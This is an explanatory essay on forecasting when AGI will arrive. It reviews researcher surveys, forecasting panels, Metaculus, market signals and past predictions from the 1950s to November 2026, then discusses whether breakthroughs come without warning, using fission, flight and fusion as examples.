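The surveys reflect the views of only those who choose to reply. AI Impacts' response rate fell from 21 per cent of the researchers it contacted in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. A low response rate can skew the results if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. If half of the 15 per cent who replied in 2023 expected HLMI by 2047, but only 40 per cent of the others did, the share among everyone contacted would be about 42 per cent, and their median date would be later than the survey's.

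AI Impacts sensibly paid respondents, sent reminders and described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to take part. Its *FAQ* reports that 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, and that only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions answered none. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

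One exception was that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average. Those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast slightly earlier. Even if half of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, they would have made up 42 per cent of respondents, and raising their share back to 50 per cent would move the average by less than a year.

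It is harder to check whether people who skip a survey hold different opinions from those who answer than whether they studied in different places. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them because he thought many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts knows of a few such cases and thinks they are too rare to matter. Its best evidence is that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer to the risk questions as everyone else. It has published less about whether people who don't respond hold different views on dates.

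Portfolio says the fourth survey's invitation list probably also under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found names. These researchers have seen the newest models, and many of them expect AGI soon. But they also have money and careers invested in it, so including more of them might not improve the forecast.

A more recent poll shows how much results can depend on who is asked and how AGI is defined. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Some 22 per cent said such a system already existed, 24 per cent expected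 one within two years and 19 per cent expected one in three to five years. The poll doesn't show that the field's forecast has moved from 2042 to the present, because the 22 per cent figure has a sampling error of about 8 points either way and the poll's definition is far easier to meet than that of HLMI.

In the Cybernews poll, two thirds of respondents thought AGI already existed or would within five years, yet 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 per cent of the sample must have given both answers. Many of these researchers apparently expect the breakthrough within five years, unless they answered the two questions without comparing them.

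### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, whose scored forecasts have been unusually accurate. In its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which each group gave an 80 per cent chance. To remove that condition, multiply each probability by 0.8:

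| By the year | Experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Experts, with no condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional forecast reaches 50 per cent in the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (50 divided by 0.8). On a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that year is 2057 or 2058, so the condition makes the date seven or eight years earlier. If the superforecasters' curve has a similar shape, their unconditional forecast reaches 50 per cent in the mid-2050s. The correction is larger when arrival is less likely. With a 95 per cent chance of arrival before 2100, the experts' date would move only to about 2052, but with a 60 per cent chance it would move beyond 2065.

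The panel also expected slower progress than METR's trend line implies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and members of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that rate, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. Even at METR's long-run pace of 207 days per doubling, a model would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow markedly, or given little weight to METR's trend.

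Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can tell whether results shift because people changed their minds or because different people answered. It has twice asked them to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose slightly over nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

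The institute settles some questions by the panel's own later opinion, which can mislead readers. Panelists predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say a "rapid" scenario best matched reality, but the institute's first report made this look like a 23 per cent chance of that scenario by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a note on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can be very different. For example, if everyone were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

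### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, which makes them look more precise than a survey's. By late July 2026, about 1,800 people had answered its "weakly general" question, and their median forecast was August 2028. At some point in the preceding year, the median had been April 2027. The median for the "first general" question, which sets a higher bar, moved much less. It was July 2032 in August 2025 and October 2032 by late July 2026.

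The median forecast moved 16 months later in one year, even though models went from failing some of the hardest benchmarks to nearly perfect scores in that time. Most of the delay may have come from a year passing without the event, as with the invented forecaster Nora. If a forecaster thinks the event has the same chance of happening each month until it happens (a constant hazard rate), her median moves a year later with every uneventful year, which would account for 12 of the 16 months. The question's rules, such as the limit on SAT papers in the training data, may account for some of the rest. Developers have little reason to stage a demonstration that meets those rules, so a forecaster who thinks the ability already exists could still sensibly give 2028.

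A group's median forecast can also move when its members change. If three forecasters give 2028, 2032 and 2040, the median is 2032. If two newcomers then add 2045 and 2050, it becomes 2040, though none of the original three changed their forecast. For this reason, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, who study the question full time, moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

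Skilled forecasters don't agree either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave AGI a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and 21 per cent by 2050. A few months later, Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent forecasting record, put the chance by 2030 at about 28 per cent.

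Different definitions explain part of the gap. Samotsvety (2023) counted AGI as having arrived once a system could pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it, and its human rival is in the top 5 per cent of people and can consult experts. This is a demanding test of conversation, but it doesn't require a robot or a commercial product. Timing may explain more, since ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts. Samotsvety's members had also followed AI much more closely than the other group. That may have made them better informed, or people who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to take up the subject. Both groups had good general forecasting records, but their forecasts differed by more than a factor of 20.

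### Interest rates and share prices

People answering a survey lose nothing by being wrong, whereas investors do, so some economists look for a forecast in market prices. The usual argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a standard model of saving,

r = ρ + θg

r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having money now to having it later, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2 per cent a year, the rate is 3 per cent. If they expected AGI to raise growth to 20 per cent, they would see little point in saving for a future in which they would be rich anyway, and lenders would have to offer about 21 per cent to attract them.

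Fear of catastrophe also raises interest rates. A 2 per cent annual chance of human extinction adds roughly 2 percentage points, because people have less reason to save for a year they may not live to see. Long-term government bonds yield far less than 21 per cent above inflation, so investors evidently don't expect an economic explosion soon.

The main objection is that investors may be wrong, and someone who knows better can't easily profit by correcting them. Suppose a trader is sure that AGI will arrive in 15 years and bets that interest rates will rise. She makes money only when other investors agree, and she may have to pay the costs of the bet for a decade first. If AGI kills everyone, she never collects, and if it makes everyone rich, the winnings hardly matter. Because traders have such weak reasons to make this bet, prices could fail to reflect good evidence for years.

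Interest rates also cannot reliably show whether investors see a moderate chance of very fast growth. If investors put a 10 per cent probability on growth of 20 per cent and otherwise expected 2 per cent, average expected growth would be 3.8 per cent, and the interest rate in the simple model would rise from 3 per cent to 4.8 per cent. Government borrowing or a change in people's saving habits could cause or hide a rise of that size.

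Share prices are even harder to interpret. High valuations for AI companies and chipmakers mean that investors expect large profits, but a company can earn those from systems well short of AGI. If investors came to expect AGI, higher expected profits would raise share prices while higher interest rates lowered them, and the two effects could offset each other. A profit of $1 billion in 20 years is worth about $550 million today at an interest rate of 3 per cent, but only about $150 million at 10 per cent.

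### Agreement and skill

Forecasts from nearly all these sources have moved earlier since 2022. The researchers' date for HLMI came forward by 18 years. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 21 per cent chance by 2050, while those on the institute's panel in 2026 gave about 40 per cent by 2047, though the members and definitions differ. These forecasts are solid evidence about opinion, and they show that more than a few enthusiasts have taken AGI this century seriously for years.

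Agreement between groups of experts and forecasters is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the groups aren't independent. They read the same announcements, look at the same charts and sometimes read one another's forecasts. An average of many guesses can be very accurate when people err in different directions. If each person's error is typically 20 years and all the errors are independent, the average of 1,600 people should be within about six months of the truth. But if half of the variance in those errors comes from something they all share, such as having just been astonished by ChatGPT, the average will typically be off by about 14 years however many people take part. A larger survey measures the field's opinion more precisely but doesn't reduce the shared error.

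Expertise doesn't remove the problem, because a researcher can know a great deal about one kind of algorithm without being good at judging the pace of a whole field. Sarma and colleagues report the institute's experts' forecasts on a question closer to their work, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter gave about 30 per cent or less. With views that far apart, many of them must be badly calibrated, and their credentials don't indicate which ones.

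Testing forecasters on short-term questions hasn't settled their disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected AGI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted 2025 developments about equally well. Two forecasters can agree closely on next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on AGI, because they disagree about what else has to happen after AI reaches those scores.

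## How past AGI forecasts have turned out

People have been predicting human-level machines for about seventy years, and many of their dates have already passed. Most early predictions that named a date were far too optimistic. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated what the next few years' models would do.

### The founders' predictions

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues gave artificial intelligence its name in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and thought ten people could make a significant advance on some part of the problem in two months. Their proposal has a reputation as a promise to solve the whole problem in one summer, but they made no such promise and gave no date for AGI.

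Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The line is usually dated to a 1965 book, which puts the deadline at 1985, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do. On a plain reading, Simon's forecast had not come true by either date.

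The most quoted prediction of the period may have been invented. In 1970 Life magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article, by Brad Darrach, is unreliable in any case. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot roaming the moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Still, Minsky had made an optimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

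I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, revised his forecasts over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine-led science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

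Muehlhauser argues that the usual story of constant over-optimism is exaggerated. He found that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts treated them as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. Some forecasters had been cautious all along. In 1977 McCarthy said AI would take between five and 500 years and needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

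In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human-level intelligence. About 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. The first two groups were wrong by any demanding definition of AGI, since the 50 years ended in 2022. The largest group's forecast, which writers seldom quote, has not been proved wrong.

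### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. They assigned each of the 95 a single median date and tested some popular beliefs about forecasters. They found no evidence that people predict AGI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They did find support for the joke that AGI is always 15 to 25 years away, since both experts and non-experts chose that range most often.

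Forecasts that always put AGI about 20 years away can be reasonable. A forecaster who thinks AGI has a constant chance of about 3.4 per cent of arriving each year will always give even odds that it arrives within the next 20 years. But if that had been the true chance every year since 1960, the probability of reaching the end of 2026 without AGI would be only about 10 per cent. So the old forecasts look too optimistic as a group, though bad luck could explain part of the error.

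Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. People still cite this as proof that expertise is worthless for such predictions, but the result came from a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public dataset recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument, but not whether the person making it was an expert. The analysis had apparently treated the two as the same. Some people appeared in both groups because they had used intuition in one place and an argument in another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error.

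The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on that column. Research on judgement suggests that experts do well where they get quick, clear feedback, as a chess player does, and nobody has had feedback on a date for AGI. The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years is also unaffected, but it may not reflect what the wider field thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one such collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

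### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts about benchmarks are much easier to grade because their target dates arrive quickly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time got about 7 per cent right. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. A Google model reached 50 per cent in the middle of 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

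Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected a top score of 14 per cent on the hard problems by the end of 2026, but a model soon scored 33 per cent. The problems change over time, and the forecasters may have had an easier or harder set in mind, so it is less certain how far the forecast was off than that it was too low.

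In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd graded his own and other people's forecasts against about 18 months of progress. When he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype, but he now thinks he underestimated how fast AI would progress.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
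|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecaster) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
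| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Date when AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

The last row is provisional because mathematicians have not formally validated OpenAI's solution, and validation could take years. By October, though, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and Todd had given the event only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Epoch AI also corrected many FrontierMath problems in 2026, so the 94 per cent score was probably on a slightly different test from the one he had in mind in 2025.

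Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a hard test has doubled its score, and if the trend holds, the next comparable step is to 8 per cent, not 6. Forecasters who add the same number of points each year will therefore predict scores that are much too low in the early part of the curve.

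The six misses in the same direction are closer to one or two independent pieces of evidence. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened METR's time horizons and brought in revenue, so anyone who failed to foresee them would get nearly every row wrong. The questions also mostly cover things that are easy to count. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he counts that forecast as correct. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests, but they have been about right on how much that would change the wider economy.

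### Dates from company leaders

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has more than once predicted a date for superhuman AI that passed without it. In 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Neither forecast came true, unless "smarter" only means better at certain exams. At the end of 2025, ordinary people could still plan better than the best models in games that came with no instructions.

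Other leaders' claims have come closer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Even at Anthropic, the share had only passed 80 per cent by May 2026, some 14 months later. The forecast was clearly wrong, but adding a year to it would have given a better prediction of 2026 than dismissing it as advertising.

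Based on cases like these, Todd suggests a rule of thumb of multiplying a company leader's predicted wait by one to three, so six months becomes six to 18. At the start of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away. The rule would extend Amodei's range to between 2027 and 2034 and Hassabis's to between 2028 and 2040. However, nobody has tested it on anything as hard as AGI. A company can put more engineers on a late product, but this may not help if the missing piece is an idea.

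### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusual because it describes events month by month, so readers can compare it with what happened. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The project later graded its own scenario, first putting actual progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and later at about 75 per cent. Todd, citing the project's August 2026 update, gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

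At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event it places in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would arrive after 37 months, in May 2028. At 75 per cent it would arrive in December 2027, and at 90 per cent in about July 2027. The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same, but the later months of the scenario depend on AI speeding up research.

The scenario also underestimated the pace of some developments. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most of the claims that can be graded so far are the less dramatic ones, such as a company's revenue or a model's coding ability in 2026. Getting these roughly right is good forecasting, but the scenario became famous for the events it describes after 2026.

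*AI 2027* tells a story close to its authors' most likely single path, but their median forecast was later. According to 80,000 Hours, they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story. Newspapers mostly missed this difference. When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence moving to 2034, but part of that delay was the gap between the story's date and the median.

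### The swings of 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, people who follow AI closely have changed their minds three times about when AGI will arrive. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many of them that it was near. During 2025, forecasts moved later again. The median date for strong AGI on Metaculus went from July 2031 at the start of that year to November 2033 about a year later, according to 80,000 Hours. By July 2026, the median had moved earlier, to October 2032.

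People changed their minds in 2025 partly because they had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at messier jobs, such as organising an event, and it mostly hadn't. 80,000 Hours also reports that over two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to one minute takes little computing power, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every question 100 minutes.

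In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought very fast progress might produce a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but there had been no great leap. Six months later, when many people had given up on such fast progress, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

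Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, published his forecasts throughout:

| Published | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Some time in 2027 |

A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The second milestone is harder, so the change between April and August was larger than it appears from the dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) nevertheless described the group's forecasts as only slightly shorter than before.

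In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change. New measurements had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace. So a good part of the change came from his impression of a model, which is legitimate evidence, rather than from a measurement.

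Forecasters should revise their forecasts as news arrives, but there is a limit to how much a consistent forecaster should expect to move. Suppose she first gives an event a probability p. If she squares each change in her probability through the day the question is settled and adds the squares, the total should average p × (1 − p). For a starting probability of 40 per cent, that average is 0.24. A forecaster who goes from 40 to 15 per cent and then to 60 has already reached 0.265, with the question still open. One such case proves little, but a community that regularly moves this much is probably overreacting to each new model.

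### November 2026

The latest turn came after METR assessed research at Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the mood going from worry to open alarm within weeks. Croxton's 19 November article for Defense One had "I was seriously wrong" in its headline, and several well-known forecasters were saying much the same about their own dates.

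- Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027.
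- Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The AI Futures Project's own model had done badly too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's result into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. In the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

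When a measurement shows something that a model rated very unlikely, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4 per cent chance. Suppose also that a report like METR's has an 80 per cent chance of finding the speed-up if it is real, and a 20 per cent chance of finding one through noise and guesswork if it isn't. After reading the report, she should raise her estimate to about 14 per cent. If the false alarm rate were only 2 per cent, she should raise it to about 63 per cent. The size of the change therefore depends mostly on the report's reliability, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

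Lifland and colleagues had evidence beyond that one report, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads. But those figures come from the same company as the report, and most of the group's extrapolations assume that a recent trend will continue for another year. thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, and complains that people who changed their minds in November had ignored months of public signs. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated Kokotajlo later that month, changed his forecast much less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

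### What the record can establish

Until AGI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Simon's deadline has passed, so we know he was wrong, but a person who said in 1960 that AGI would take 200 years can't be proven wrong until it arrives. So for now, any list of failed forecasts will contain only optimistic ones, however well or badly the pessimists reasoned. If AGI arrived in 2030, the 42 per cent in Michie's survey who said "more than 50 years" would have been right, and anyone who had said "never" would have been wrong.

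No forecast of AGI has come true under any of the stricter definitions, so nobody can yet measure how well calibrated AGI forecasts are. A missed date still counts against a forecaster who was nearly certain of it, such as one who gave AGI a 95 per cent chance of arriving by 1985, but it barely counts against one who gave it a 10 per cent chance.

The record of short-range forecasts is more balanced, because those questions can resolve either way. People have said repeatedly since 2022 that progress is about to stop, and models have kept improving, which is a decent reason to doubt anyone who says it now. The record also suggests that forecasters' ranges are too narrow. Ajeya Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile range for the best METR horizon at the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours, and a model was already measured at 16 hours or more in May.

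A forecaster who does well over short periods may still predict the date of AGI poorly, because that date also depends on whether models can learn to do the work that no test measures.

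## Whether a breakthrough can arrive without warning

Lex Fridman told Pinker that our ignorance of how to build AGI could "change overnight", and experts have famously written off technologies shortly before someone made them work. People who argue about AI often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford on atomic power and Wilbur Wright on flight. Both stories are mostly true, but their popular versions leave out how much warning there was. We also can't use them to estimate how often such surprises happen, because that requires a count that includes technologies nobody tells stories about.

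### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea of a nuclear chain reaction to 12 September. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single reaction would lead to two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, about 10^24 atoms would be reacting, the number in nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

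Rutherford, a leading expert, dismissed atomic power, and within about a day an outsider had found the principle behind it. But the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, partly because nobody is sure what Rutherford said. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote a version in which he dismissed only what could be done "with our present knowledge" and existing means. The newspaper cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) has no such limit, and according to a 1939 biography, he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy commercially.

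Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. Very few protons hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than the collisions released. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) also reports a historian's theory that Rutherford played down atomic power to delay a terrible weapon.

Szilard had an idea but no reactor. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes Szilard's 1934 patent as a confused mixture of right and wrong guesses. One proposed reaction relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed, and Szilard didn't know of any element that would work. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have ignored the patent. He also notes that historians dispute exactly when Szilard had the idea.

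The missing discovery was fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium's. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the first evidence of it in 1938 (Europhysics News, 2011). Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after the "moonshine" speech (Wattenberg, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, 1993). A reactor first generated electricity in 1951 (Europhysics News, 2011).

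Physicists had also been discussing atomic energy for decades. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator, and by 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel. Yet Badash and colleagues found that fission still came as a shock, and that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon, if it was ever built, would be built by the next generation. The experts hadn't foreseen the mechanism, and once they had it, they greatly overestimated how much work was left before the first bomb, which took six years.

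### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright's mistake is more striking because he was predicting his own work. In a 1908 speech, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for 50 years". They flew in December 1903. The quotation appears in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, but Time gives the 1901 forecast as a thousand years. Wright was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier. He had made it shortly after disappointing glider trials, so it may have expressed his mood more than a considered estimate.

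A letter he wrote in January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, is better evidence because it records a forecast while he still held it. He told Chanute, a fellow aviation pioneer, that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He pointed out that three aviators working in France had wrongly predicted two years earlier that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. But on 13 January 1908, Henri Farman won a French prize for the first circular flight of more than a kilometre. This may not have refuted Wright's forecast, since the French arguably still lacked the Wrights' control in the air. Even so, Wright was a doubtful guide to when others would build a working aeroplane, although he knew more than anyone about how to do it.

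### Fusion, and the stories nobody tells

Controlled fusion, which would produce power by joining light nuclei, has by contrast taken longer than predicted. The United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to control the process within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity, though physicists have made real progress. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

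Fission is a useful comparison for fusion because the same profession worked on both, with good theory and a lot of government money. Fission went from discovery to a working reactor in four years. A forecaster in 1955 who had seen that could reasonably have expected fusion to follow soon.

People retell the fission story to show that experts underestimate progress, and this biases the sample of predictions we remember. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposed technologies, and ten of them arrive within three years. Those ten dismissals become famous, and people forget the other 990. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think an expert's dismissal means nothing, even though 99 per cent of the dismissals in this example were right. The Rutherford and Wright cases therefore show that experts can be badly wrong about something close at hand, but not how often this happens.

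### How often technological trends jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the most thorough attempt at such an estimate. It examines records such as the tallest building, the fastest Atlantic crossing and the most powerful explosive, and measures each jump by how many years of normal progress it contained. If a record rose by two units a year until it reached 600, then reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year jump.

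Some trends are so irregular that a large jump means little. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump fell clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend.

| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends studied | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years that was clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 |
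| Events that caused those clear 100-year jumps | 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the best-known of the ten events. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, pound for pound, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts counts that jump as roughly 7,000 years of progress at once.

Most of the other events were easier to explain. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several that happened because someone decided to build something enormous, such as the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Others happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first nonstop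 flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missile flight in 1957.

High-temperature superconductors were discovered with much less warning. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists understood the standard theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at around that temperature in an unexpected kind of ceramic, and the next year a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

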